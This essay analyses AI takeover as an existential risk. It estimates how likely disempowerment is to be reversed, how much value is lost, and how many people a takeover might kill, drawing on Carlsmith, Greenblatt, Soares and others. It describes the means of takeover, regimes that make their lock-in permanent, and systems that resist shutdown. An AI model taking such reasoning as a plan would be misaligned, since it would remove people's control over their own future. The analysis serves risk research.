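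A split among AI systems could help people if one side wanted their support. *Democracy by Mistake* mentions a theory that human elites sometimes liberalise to win allies against a rival faction. But those elites wanted support from people who could fight, work or vote. People would have much less to offer after a long period of disempowerment, so a split in the first decade would help them far more than one in the second century.

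Some AI systems might side with people anyway, because their makers succeeded in giving them the intended goals. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because AI agents can break the law and undermine the regime, and no threat can force them to confess or obey. The argument is about human rulers. An AI ruler would also have to rely on other AI systems, but it might be able to inspect and retrain them, which would work better than threats. Its most likely opponents would be systems it didn't build and didn't yet control.

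Even with such allies, people would need more than a way to switch AI systems off. Sienicki and Sienicki note that shutting down one system may not stop a process that runs across many organisations, and that essential services need independent alternatives before the systems they rely on can be shut down safely.

The fall of an AI regime would not necessarily count as recovery, because another AI might replace it. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) catalogued every breakdown of an autocracy between 1946 and 2010 in countries of more than a million people, and some of them led only to another autocracy. Even if an AI ruler's goals drift, they may not drift towards restoring human control. The probability to estimate is therefore that people regain control, not just that the regime falls.

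### The arithmetic of reversal

Let r₁ be the chance that people regain control in the first year, r₂ the chance that they do so in the second year if they haven't already, and so on. The share of such regimes still in place after *n* years is

(1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ)

If a regime has a constant 1 per cent chance of ending each year, its chance of lasting n years is 0.99ⁿ. About 37 per cent of such regimes would last 100 years, and about 0.004 per cent would last 1,000. Cutting the annual chance to 0.01 per cent would only postpone the end. About 90 per cent would then last 1,000 years, but only 0.005 per cent would last 100,000.

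The result is very different if the yearly chance of a regime ending halves every ten years. Ten years at 1 per cent, ten at 0.5, ten at 0.25 and so on add up to only about 20 per cent, however long one waits, so about 82 per cent of the regimes never end.

| Yearly chance of reversal | In place after 100 years | In place after 1,000 years | Never reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 37% | 0.004% | 0% |
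| 1%, halving every decade | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| 1%, halving every 50 years | 47% | 37% | 37% |
| 5%, halving every decade | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| 1%, halving every decade until it reaches 0.1% | 78% | 32% | 0% |
| 1 in 100, then 1 in 101, then 1 in 102, and so on | 50% | 9% | 0% |

Permanence therefore depends on whether, and how fast, the chance of reversal falls towards zero. In the fifth row, a small risk that never goes away, perhaps of a catastrophic mistake, eventually ends every regime. In the last row, the chance of reversal does approach zero, but so slowly that the yearly chances still add up without limit.

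MacAskill's idea of "lock-in escape velocity" describes how the chance might fall. Leaders who are secure for ten years use that time to make themselves secure for another twenty, then another forty, and so on. If each period carries a 5 per cent risk of losing power, 70 per cent of such regimes survive seven periods (1,270 years) and 28 per cent survive 25 (more than 300 million years). None of them is strictly permanent, because the risk per period never falls, but MacAskill estimates that Earth will stay habitable for only hundreds of millions of years.

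An 82 per cent chance that the loss is permanent may still not satisfy every definition of existential catastrophe. The earlier illustration of Greaves's definition used a value of 100 if people recover and 2 if they don't. With those values, an 18 per cent chance of recovery means an expected loss of about 80 per cent, which passes her lower threshold but not her higher one.

If one dominant system took over deliberately, the chance of reversal would probably fall quickly, because the system would be working to close each way back and the ways human rule usually ends would mostly be unavailable. In the table's second row, more than half of all reversals happen in the first ten years, so how much people can still do just after they lose control matters most. Nobody is trying to make gradual disempowerment last, so its chance of reversal might stay level for a long time, or fall only slowly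 as people lose skills, unless some system later used people's dependence to take over deliberately. A forecaster should therefore estimate the chance of permanence separately for each route, with a lower one for the gradual route.

A forecaster who can't decide between two patterns for the yearly chance that a regime ends should average the outcomes they predict, not the yearly rates. If the chance is equally likely to stay at 1 per cent or to start at 1 per cent and halve every decade, the forecaster should conclude that about 41 per cent of such regimes would never end. Averaging the rates would give a yearly chance that never drops below 0.5 per cent, which wrongly implies that every such regime eventually ends.

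## Judging how much is lost if people live on without control

The loss from permanently losing control may be large or small, depending on what the future is worth afterwards. Carlsmith makes this a separate premise in his argument about power-seeking AI. The argument has six premises about the years up to 2070, and he gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones were true. In 2023 the forecasting firm Good Judgment asked a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events, about the same premises.

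| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that make plans, understand power and beat the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power against human wishes but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
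| Some systems in use do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |

Carlsmith's figures multiply to about 5 per cent. He was unsure of them. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent, depending partly on his mood, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent. The superforecasters' figures multiply to about 0.2 per cent, yet they put the chance that all six premises are true at 1 per cent. The higher figure is odd because their first five figures imply only a 0.5 per cent chance of disempowerment. Each figure is a median of many answers, so the product may not match any one forecaster's view. On a separate question, they gave a 6 per cent chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by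 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070.

Most of the disagreement is about whether misaligned AI would gain permanent power, but the last row also affects the total. If Carlsmith had used the superforecasters' 40 per cent there and kept his other figures, his total would have fallen from 5.1 to 2.2 per cent, without any change in what he expected AI systems to do.

Carlsmith admitted that he hadn't thought much about this premise. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, lists it as a separate claim but reviews the evidence only for misalignment and power-seeking. The superforecasters' answer did not persuade Carlsmith, who thought the question was largely ethical. His objection is reasonable, because superforecasters earn their reputation on questions that events eventually settle, and no event will settle how valuable a future is. The same problem is a reason not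 to rely on his own estimate of 95 per cent.

Both figures cover cases where everyone dies as well as cases where people survive, because the fifth premise doesn't say whether people live or die. Suppose that half of these disempowerments killed everyone and that each of those was an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith would then need to give 90 per cent to the cases with survivors to get an average of 95 per cent. The superforecasters' 40 per cent would be impossible, since the lethal cases alone would make the average at least 50 per cent. They must have expected fewer deaths, or thought that even human extinction might not be an existential catastrophe if AI systems carried on, or understood the question in some other way.

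### A formula for the loss

Two quantities do most of the work in this dispute. Let *h* be the share of civilisation's future resources that still goes to people's own lives. AI systems use the rest, and *v* is the value they get out of it as a fraction of what human-guided use would have achieved. If the whole human-guided future is worth 1, what remains after the takeover is h + (1 − h)v, so the loss is

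1 − (h + (1 − h)v)

which simplifies to (1 − h)(1 − v).

| Share that goes to people (*h*) | Loss if v = 0 | Loss if v = 0.1 | Loss if v = 0.5 | Loss if v = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near zero | 100% | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 81% | 45% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 45% | 25% | 5% |

In the running example, AI-run firms feed and house everyone, and *h* measures what they spend on doing so. People who think the loss would be enormous usually assume that *h* is close to zero because most resources lie beyond Earth. A civilisation starting here might reach roughly 4 billion galaxies, so even if people kept the whole Milky Way, *h* would be about 0.00000000025 and the size of the loss would depend almost entirely on *v*. The loss would exceed 50 per cent, the lower threshold Greaves considers, if *v* were below 0.5, and 90 per cent, the higher one, if *v* were below 0.1.

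Someone who expects civilisation to stay on Earth will get a different answer. If AI systems spent half of the planet's output on people, the loss could not exceed half, even if they wasted the rest.

The formula also treats value as proportional to resources, which is open to doubt. Perhaps a second galaxy full of happy people adds much less than the first, because what matters is having some great art, some deep friendships and some knowledge of physics, and one galaxy has room for all of that. On this view, *h* should be the survivors' share of the value, which could be far larger than their share of the resources.

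The value of *v* also depends on what the AI systems are compared with. Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe by the futures that civilisation "could realistically develop", so the comparison should be with what people would really have done, including their wars and foolish decisions. If people would have wasted most of the resources themselves, *v* could be close to 1 even for rather mediocre AI systems, or above 1 for good ones. A forecaster who is pessimistic about humanity's prospects should therefore expect to lose less from disempowerment, but might also doubt that people who would waste their resources would build good AI.

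Nobody knows *v*, and this uncertainty makes the last premise ambiguous. Suppose a forecaster takes *h* as zero and thinks *v* has a 60 per cent chance of being 0, a 25 per cent chance of being 0.3 and a 15 per cent chance of being 0.9. The expected loss is then 79 per cent. The chance that more than half of the value is lost is 85 per cent, and the chance that more than 90 per cent is lost is 60 per cent. So this forecaster could reasonably answer 79, 85 or 60 per cent without changing any belief about AI. Some of the gap between 95 and 40 per cent may come from people using different thresholds, though probably not all of it does.

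### Whether AI systems would use the resources well

Carlsmith rejects the most hopeful argument for a high *v*, that sufficiently intelligent systems would recognise the right goals and pursue them. If a system is programmed to lose at chess, he argues, making it more intelligent will make it better at losing, and won't lead it to try to win or to reduce poverty instead. He finds it harder to assess a related argument, that advanced systems would converge on cooperative behaviour because cooperation benefits them. But he thinks it unwise to rely on this when the AI systems are much more powerful than the people they would cooperate with, and he notes that clever, strategic humans have committed many atrocities.

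He also mentions more modest grounds for hope. The AI systems might be conscious and enjoy their existence, or get what they want, or share some human values even though their makers didn't fully succeed. Any of these could raise *v* well above zero. He didn't pursue them, and they are probably the weakest point in his 95 per cent figure.

How much they help depends partly on what people value about humanity. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, examines the idea that humanity consists of abilities and achievements, such as reasoning, art, science and social relationships, rather than membership of a species. If so, humanity could continue without any humans, and AI systems that did these things well might count as carrying it on. For someone who thinks that only pleasure and suffering matter, *v* is zero if the systems feel nothing, whatever they achieve.

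A common argument on the other side is that nearly all possible goals are worthless from a human point of view, so a misaligned system's goals probably are too. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives reason to distrust arguments of this kind. He is criticising a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which considers all the ways of reassigning an agent's values among the possible outcomes. Under most of these arrangements, the agent does best by keeping its options open, which means not being switched off. Thorstad replies that the number of arrangements is little guide to which one an agent will have. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone could swap the two numbers on paper, but he didn't come to hold his actual values by luck.

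The same reply applies to *v*. Training doesn't pick goals at random, and it exposes language models to an enormous amount of human moral thought. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. That shows the model can recognise the right answer in a conversation, but it's much weaker evidence about what a far more capable system would do with a galaxy. Still, anyone who puts *v* near zero needs an argument about what training produces, not just a count of possible goals.

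But Thorstad's main argument also gives a reason to expect a low *v* after a takeover. He points out that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned, but it wouldn't seize the world over it. A system would seize the world only if it cared far too little about disempowering people, or valued something else enough to outweigh the harm. Thorstad thinks the usual arguments fail to show that anyone will build such systems. If he is right, takeovers are less likely than Carlsmith supposed, but any that happened would come from systems with unusually bad goals, so they would tend to leave less of value than an ordinary misaligned system would.

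Gradual disempowerment has no filter of this kind. Systems with nearly the right goals could end up running everything because they were cheaper, and *v* might then be quite high. Or competition might force the systems to put all their resources into growth, whatever their goals were. A forecaster should use a separate range for *v* on each route, with a wider one for the gradual route.

Thorstad also reads Bales as arguing that many senses of disempowerment could fall well short of existential catastrophe. That seems right, since the word could cover a period of domination that people escape, leaving most of the future intact. It is less clearly right about the outcome discussed here, in which all of humanity permanently loses control of civilisation's main resources. That outcome falls short of existential catastrophe only if people's share holds much of the value or if the AI systems use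 the rest well. In Bales's example, people keep Earth while AI systems settle the galaxy. There *h* is tiny, so whether the outcome is a catastrophe depends almost entirely on what the AI systems build.

### What survival is worth

*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) recounts a conversation with someone who builds AI at one of the big laboratories. He expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule everyone permanently. This wasn't the outcome he preferred, but he thought it much better than what he most feared, "which is that we might all die."

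For people alive today, he is clearly right. If 8 billion people have about 40 years left each, they would lose about 320 billion years of life if humanity went extinct, and none if they lived comfortably under AI rule. They might even live longer if the AI systems are good at medicine.

In the long-run calculation, by contrast, the loss is almost the same whether an AI system takes control and kills everyone or takes control and leaves people in comfort. If it kills everyone and uses all the resources itself, the loss is 1 − *v*. If it leaves people in comfort, the loss is (1 − *h*)(1 − *v*), which is nearly the same when *h* is tiny. So anyone who calls a lethal takeover an existential catastrophe because of the lost future should say the same of a non-lethal takeover by a system with the same plans. This is probably the best argument for the reply to the weapons objection.

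However, the argument relies on the two systems having the same plans, and people's survival is some evidence that they don't. A system might keep people comfortable because it cares about them a little, in which case it may care about other good things too, and *v* should be higher. But if it does so because it needs their labour or fears their weapons, their survival isn't evidence of how it will use the rest of the universe. A forecaster should raise *v* somewhat when people survive, but there's no obvious way to decide how much.

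A critic could also reject the long-run calculation altogether. Thorstad mentions philosophers who hold that creating happy people doesn't make the world better, since someone who never exists misses nothing. On that view, trillions of unlived lives in other galaxies are no loss. A takeover is bad only because of what it does to people who exist or will exist anyway, and if those people are comfortable, they have lost only control. The weapons objectors would then be right to concentrate on mass death.

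Giving no weight to future lives as such is a respectable position, and the formula can't refute it, because the formula assumes that unlived lives count. But the position weakens the case for keeping a budget of existential risks. The usual reason for separating a disaster that kills everyone from one that kills 99 per cent of people is that the first also ends the future. A critic who holds this position loses most of that reason, and should perhaps keep a budget of expected deaths instead.

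### Whether comfortable subjection is bad in itself

Mills (2026) notes in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that Elon Musk has said for more than a decade that superintelligence would make people "like pet Labradors". A well-kept Labrador has a good life, but people, unlike Labradors, have views on how the place they live in should be run. In the running example, someone may spend years working out how to improve the schools, persuade all her neighbours, and find that it makes no difference because the ministry was never going to listen. Something has gone wrong in her life that can't go wrong in a dog's, even though she is well fed.

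Most people would probably agree that living on without control is bad, but it is harder to judge whether it is bad enough to be an existential catastrophe. Suppose subjection makes each survivor's life 40 per cent worse. If people's lives on Earth are a tiny part of the value at stake, this barely changes the total, so the overall loss is close to zero if AI systems use everything else well.

To get a different result, one has to think that human control affects the value of the whole future, including the parts that people never see. Let *c* be the fraction of all remaining value that disappears because people no longer direct events. The loss becomes

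1 − (1 − c)(h + (1 − h)v)

If the AI systems are otherwise perfect (*v* = 1), the loss is *c*. A comfortable life under their control would then be an existential catastrophe, by the 50 per cent threshold, only if human self-direction accounted for more than half of the value civilisation could achieve.

Finneron-Burns discusses some views that could support a figure that high. She quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's description of people who care less about the sum of happiness than about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just worldwide community. Such people might say that a discovery is worth much less to humanity if no human helped make it, or that a world can't be wholly just if billions of its inhabitants permanently have no say in it. The argument from justice seems better, because the one from discovery is open to her point that humanity's achievements might continue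 without humans, in which case the AI systems' physics and symphonies would count as well.

She also imagines people who become so dependent on technology that they lose their intelligence. They would still be *Homo sapiens*, but she suspects that many of us would say humanity had ended, and that those who value human achievement shouldn't prefer this to extinction. Comfortable people under AI rule might also lose their intelligence over many generations, because nothing would depend on their being able to think. But they might not, since people still play chess even though machines are far better at it.

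One can also object that taking control of people's future wrongs them, however much or little value is lost. That may be a good reason to prevent a benevolent takeover. But the definitions of existential catastrophe concern lost value or potential, so a wrong that reduced these only slightly wouldn't belong in an estimate of existential risk.

### Futures worse than extinction

In the formula, *v* can be negative, which means the AI systems' use of the universe does more harm than good. If *v* were −0.1 and *h* were near zero, the loss would be 110 per cent, and by this measure it would have been better if civilisation had ended.

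Finneron-Burns describes one such case, "Hell on Earth", in which everyone survives but has a wretched life, perhaps because of a totalitarian world government. Extinction would at least end the suffering and prevent more people from being born into it. She suspects that most of us wouldn't regard humanity as having survived in this case. A permanent AI regime that kept people in misery would fit her description. A weapon-based estimate would leave it out, because such a regime need not kill anyone.

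The survivors in the running example are comfortable, so the suffering would have to be somewhere else. Carlsmith thinks that sufficiently sophisticated AI systems may be moral patients, meaning beings whose interests matter for their own sake, and that people have very little idea how to tell which ones are. A ruling system that created vast numbers of such minds to do its work might not care whether they suffered, and people on Earth could live pleasant lives without learning about it. But people who stayed in control could also make digital minds suffer, through ignorance or greed, and that would lower the value of the human-guided future against which *v* is measured.

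There is no good evidence about how likely a negative *v* is, but the likelihood matters to the estimate because a small chance of a very bad future can outweigh a larger chance of a fairly good one. With a 90 per cent chance that *v* is 0.3 and a 10 per cent chance that it is −3, the average is −0.03. A forecaster who reports only whether the outcome is an existential catastrophe will miss this, since a loss of 95 per cent and a loss of 400 per cent both count as one.

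### Whether consent would make a difference

Carlsmith's last premise covers only disempowerment that people didn't intend. He allows that AI systems might one day have just claims to political rights, but he wants people to keep control until they are mature enough to understand the options. In November 2026, leaders of the main AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever choose to hand decisions to superintelligence.

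On 25 November, Mills reported in Axios that some Anthropic employees believed humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view compare it to driving, where they say it is logical for people to drive much less once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer. Mills also collected past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said that people will want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, but that there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they decide less well. In a 2024 essay, Amodei had also described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in humans.

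Amodei answered the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei opposes letting AI govern but thinks that letting it drive cars or design cancer drugs from start to finish is often desirable and will save many lives. Castro (2026) adds in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, in which faster decisions don't justify giving up self-determination. The Straits Times (2026) notes in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* that he didn't address his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks that readers can reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing,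 and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit.

Amodei's rivals had already said they favored human control. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that nobody should be content with a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Amodei replied by accusing unnamed competitors of repeating slogans about human agency while building much the same products, and that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him. A few days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* went a little beyond slogans by giving human control as a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

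None of these leaders publicly defends a permanent handover. Amodei usefully distinguishes governing from doing a task, which the comparison with self-driving cars fails to do. Everyone agrees that fewer road deaths are better, so accident figures are a good measure of how well the cars are doing. Governing includes deciding what to aim for, which no such figures can settle. Passengers can also go back to driving, and voters can ban the cars. But the line between tasks and government may blur in practice. If AI systems design the taxes, run the courts and plan the power grid, each as a separate task, people may have little governing left to do.

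Some people accept a handover only because they are resigned to it. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, describes a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. He said in a lecture that people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they agree it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), an essay adapted from the lecture, considers how people could keep control of their institutions. The laboratory worker whom Teslo met fits Ball's description, since he said he could see no other option once superintelligence arrived. Carlsmith asks that people choose a handover on purpose, and going along with one because it seems unstoppable does not meet that standard.

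It also matters who consents. Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports a handover, but this was only Teslo's impression three weeks after she moved to San Francisco. Even unanimous support would be the consent of a small profession, and Williams says that the general public strongly dislikes the idea. The public's agreement could not count for much either if people no longer understood what they were agreeing to. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more.

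Even if nearly everyone agreed to give AI systems control after a long and honest debate, their consent would not enter the formula for the loss. If the systems then wasted the universe, as much value would be lost as if they had seized control. This is why Bostrom and Ord count chosen futures among the possible catastrophes. Consent could still lower the expected loss indirectly, because people who were free to refuse would probably test the systems first and hand power only to ones that seemed likely to use it well.

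People who agreed to the handover would have much less reason to complain that the systems had wronged them. Their grandchildren could still make that complaint, because they would be born under the arrangement with no way to end it. If each generation could revoke the handover and have that decision carried out, people would still hold the final say, and a forecaster shouldn't count the arrangement as permanent disempowerment.

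## Estimating how many takeovers would leave most people alive

Someone could accept that comfortable subjection might be an existential catastrophe and still defend the weapons objection. They could argue that people would resist losing control, that controlling people who resist requires force, and that a real takeover would therefore involve mass killing with weapons the risk budget already lists.

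This combines two claims, that a takeover would kill most people and that it would do so with nuclear weapons or pathogens.

Human coups offer some evidence on the first claim. *Will there be blood?* (De Bruin 2019) reports that just under half of coup attempts involve any deaths. Its data on 377 attempts between 1950 and 2017 show less violence in coups against military regimes than against civilian dictatorships, partly because military rulers are better at judging whether a coup will succeed. If that carries over to AI, a system with obviously overwhelming strength might take power with few deaths, while one whose strength was in doubt would have to fight. But people who stage coups usually want a working country to rule, and an AI system may have no use for people.

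### Sorting takeovers by means

The second claim is easier to check, because it depends on how AI systems win control and what they do with it.

| Means | What happens | Deaths | Would a nuclear or pandemic row contain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No force | People come to depend on AI systems or strike bargains with them | Few or none | No |
| Threats | AI systems command the armed forces, and governments give in | Few, if the threats work | Only if someone carries out a nuclear or biological threat |
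| Conventional force | Automated police and soldiers put down resistance | Hundreds to many millions, or more | No |
| Weapons of mass destruction | A nuclear war or engineered pandemic removes resistance | Up to billions | Yes |
| Side effects of industrial growth | Machines take the land, or ruin the climate, that people need to live | Up to everyone | No |

Deaths from industrial growth would mostly come after people had lost control. An AI system could gain power without force and then kill everyone as a by-product of building factories, so a forecaster has to record both how a takeover happens and what happens afterward.

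Critch and Tsimerman (2025) describe a future of this kind in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*. They sort scenarios in which AI kills nearly everyone according to who intended the killing: states, institutions, individuals, the AI itself, or nobody. In the scenario where nobody intended it, robots gain legal rights and people lose their economic and political influence, much as in gradual disempowerment. Covering farmland with solar panels then pays better than growing food. Machines kill some people who revolt, but most of the remaining population dies of hunger or other side effects within a few years.

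That scenario involves no nuclear weapons or pathogens. A critic could count it under Ord's row for other environmental damage, but few people estimating that row would have considered robots owning land. Another of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, in which a robotics company at war with governments releases pathogens, belongs under pandemics.

Ord's table also has no row for conventional force. If an automated army killed a billion people while taking power, their deaths would have no obvious place in a budget without an AI row. So even if every takeover were lethal, the objector would still have to show that the deaths came from the listed weapons.

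A takeover can also use a listed weapon and leave most people alive. For example, a nuclear war that killed a fifth of humanity and put AI systems permanently in charge would belong partly in the nuclear row.

### Whether an indifferent AI would kill everyone

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an AI takeover would lead to human extinction. He wrote that an AI completely indifferent to people could use the energy in living things, and that Earth would freeze if the AI enclosed the sun to collect solar power. People who had built one superintelligence might also build a rival, and he thought killing them would be easier for the AI than guarding against that.

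He also didn't expect trade to protect people, because a capable enough system could turn the matter they are made of into a better trading partner. He pointed to horses, whose numbers fell sharply once there were cars. Some horses remain because some people like them. He thought getting an AI system to like people even slightly would be almost as hard as giving it the right goals altogether.

Christiano replied that a takeover was reasonably likely to kill billions, but put the chance closer to 50 per cent than 99. His main complaint was that Soares hadn't compared quantities. He guessed that killing people would increase an AI system's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. He thought sparing them would mainly require the system to develop slowly enough to keep Earth habitable, which he expected to delay it by closer to a month than a year.

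When keeping people alive would take so small a share of an AI's resources, a very weak preference can decide whether it does so. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on things like preserving the environment or respecting gods they don't believe in. Christiano thought an AI system could easily end up with a similar concern for the civilisation that made it. It could also end up with a weak preference for people's deaths, which would be just as decisive.

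He had other reasons for expecting deaths. AI systems at war with each other might seize what people need to live, because a lead of a few days could decide the war. A fairly weak system might kill many people because it had no safer way to deal with their opposition. Or a system's goal might be incompatible with human life, such as turning the whole Earth into a data centre. He thought each of these more likely than extinction through complete indifference.

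Soares answered that he had meant only to explain what an indifferent system would do. He thought AI was moderately likely to care a little about something resembling humans, but he expected it to build an improved imitation of humanity, which he counted as killing us. He allowed that a remnant might survive, perhaps in an alien zoo, but hadn't thought much about it because he cared far more about what happened to the rest of the universe.

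So the disagreement was partly over what counts as death and partly over how common indifference would be. Another commenter addressed the danger of a rival superintelligence, arguing that several superintelligent guards for every living human would use few resources compared with keeping the humans fed. That seems a good answer for an AI system with complete control, but it doesn't help while the system is still fighting for control.

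### What it would cost to spare people

Ryan Greenblatt developed Christiano's side of the argument in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He estimates that keeping people physically alive would delay an AI system's industrial growth by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. The delay would reduce the resources the system could eventually reach by well under a billionth. Keeping people only as uploaded minds might reduce them by a trillionth.

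A system that cared only this much might boil the oceans and keep people in shelters. They would be alive but much worse off than the comfortable citizens in the running example. The share of takeovers that people survive is therefore larger than the share that resemble that example.

Greenblatt thinks AI systems might spare people because the systems care about them or because they would get something in return from someone else. That exchange could be with aliens the systems meet later. It could also be acausal trade, in which parties who can never communicate each act as the other would want because each can predict what the other will do. He later guessed that trade accounted for about 60 per cent of his hope and the systems' own concern for 40 per cent. It's hard to see what observation could confirm the part about trade.

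In the comments under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, one reader objected that a slight preference for something doesn't guarantee it a small share of resources. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents will spend their whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1 per cent of it on apples. Similarly, an AI system might prefer a universe with people to an otherwise identical one without them, but prefer an extra galaxy to having people.

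Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of concern, which leads a system to give up a small fraction of whatever it has. Humans seem to have a similar concern, since few would kill the inhabitants of an alien planet just to get their territory, however useful. An AI system trained on human writing might well acquire this attitude. But the fact that it would give up little by sparing people doesn't show that it would spare them, because that fact matters only if the system has this kind of concern.

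Competition can also put an AI that spares people at a disadvantage. Suppose two AI economies of equal size each double every month, and one of them pauses for a month to move people to safety. It now has a third of the combined total instead of half. That pause might decide who wins the race, even though a month is almost nothing across the whole future. Greenblatt lists a race among AI systems that can't coordinate as one reason a small concern for people might not save them. Impatience is another, though he notes that an impatient system would have less to gain from a takeover and more reason to accept a deal with people.

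### Whether people would be worth keeping

People might also survive because they are useful. The economist Henry Thompson makes this argument in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), assuming that a superintelligence gives no weight to human welfare and wants what people own or produce.

If people can move between rival AI systems, a system that takes too much from them will lose its producers. If a single system has trapped everyone, it has an interest in keeping them productive, as a long-lived autocrat does. Even a system with no long-term interest in people may have to pay in advance for goods it would otherwise have stolen, because people can refuse to produce more than they need to live.

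A simple example shows why patience matters in the case of a single ruler. Suppose people produce goods worth 100 each year. The AI system can take everything once, after which production stops, or take 40 every year. If it values each year's takings at a fraction *d* of the previous year's, the yearly takings are worth

40 ÷ (1 − d)

This is more than 100 whenever *d* is above 0.6. A system that gives next year nearly as much weight as this year will therefore tax people and keep them alive.

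Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the system, they can't leave, and the system is short-sighted. This conclusion is weak because it assumes people's output is worth having. If machines could use the same land and energy to produce goods worth 10,000 a year, taxing people 40 would be a poor use of the land. Soares's horses were in that position. Usefulness protects people best early on, while AI systems still depend on human workers, and it may give people time to strike other bargains, but it's a poor reason to expect them to survive for centuries.

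### An estimate built up from causes of death

Greenblatt estimates the death toll by adding up three causes, starting with industrial growth. He gives an 85 per cent chance that AI systems have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20 per cent chance that a small motive isn't enough. The chance that they have such a motive and that it is enough is therefore about 70 per cent (0.85 × 0.8). He then adjusts for the chance of a much stronger motive, and for systems that don't want rapid growth, and arrives at a 25 per cent chance that growth kills a large fraction of people, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

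The second cause is an active wish by AI to kill people, or to change them so much that it amounts to killing them. This might arise because people are a large part of what AI is trained on. He thinks it unlikely, and gives it an 8 per cent chance of causing many deaths and a 4 per cent chance of causing extinction.

The last is the takeover itself, since killing people might help AI systems win or keep power. Failed attempts along the way could also be deadly, especially if there were many rogue systems. If industrial growth doesn't cause extinction, he expects the struggle for power to kill about 25 per cent of people on average, with a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone.

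Together these give about a 25 per cent chance of extinction. He expects an average of 35 per cent of people to die in the other 75 per cent of takeovers, which adds roughly 25 percentage points to the expected share of deaths. In total, he expects about half of all people alive at the time to die.

On these figures, well over half of the extinction risk comes from industrial growth, which the nuclear and pandemic rows don't include. The objector's argument about resistance is about the struggle for power, which contributes only about a fifth of the risk.

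Readers of the notes challenged that low figure. One argued that human coup leaders avoid slaughter because they need people to rule over, while AI systems wouldn't need them. Greenblatt answered that rulers who live on mineral wealth also need few citizens, and that coups are still surprisingly bloodless. Killing can also provoke a stronger response, so a system steadily gaining power may do better to wait. Another reader thought AI systems could readily use existing nuclear arsenals to remove resistance. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear war would kill less than a quarter of humanity, and RAND's researchers also thought that killing everyone would be extremely hard.

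A forecaster can't infer from an average death toll of 50 per cent how often most people would survive a takeover. Greenblatt estimates that 75 per cent of takeovers avoid extinction and that these kill 35 per cent of people on average. If each of these killed exactly 35 per cent, most people would survive in 75 per cent of all takeovers. But if 70 per cent of them killed just over half of humanity and the rest killed almost nobody, the average would be about the same, and most people would survive in only about 23 per cent of all takeovers. His notes are therefore consistent with most people surviving in anywhere from about 23 to 75 per cent of takeovers.

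Greenblatt had given more direct estimates in a comment under Soares's post. He first gave a 50 per cent chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 per cent of people. He later lowered that to about 20 per cent, and put the chance that more than half of people would die at 40 per cent. The revised figures imply a 60 per cent chance that a takeover would leave at least half of humanity alive.

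### Few deaths or nearly everyone

In a 2026 response to Greenblatt, John Clark Levin says he thinks takeovers that kill around half of humanity are very unlikely. His first reason is that people would fight back. If the oceans were about to boil, for example, people would resist desperately, and either they would win or the AI system would exterminate them to remove the threat. He therefore sees few stable outcomes in which a system kills billions and then leaves the survivors alive.

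He also argues that societies can withstand an attack until their defences fail, and then lose almost everything. Hospitals keep pandemic deaths low until they are overwhelmed, and an army can protect civilians from massacre until it is defeated. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. Among the fatal ones, about half kill everyone on board and only a few kill an intermediate share. He also doubts that a rogue system would calmly calculate what it would lose by sparing people, since current AI systems often misbehave in ways that look irrational.

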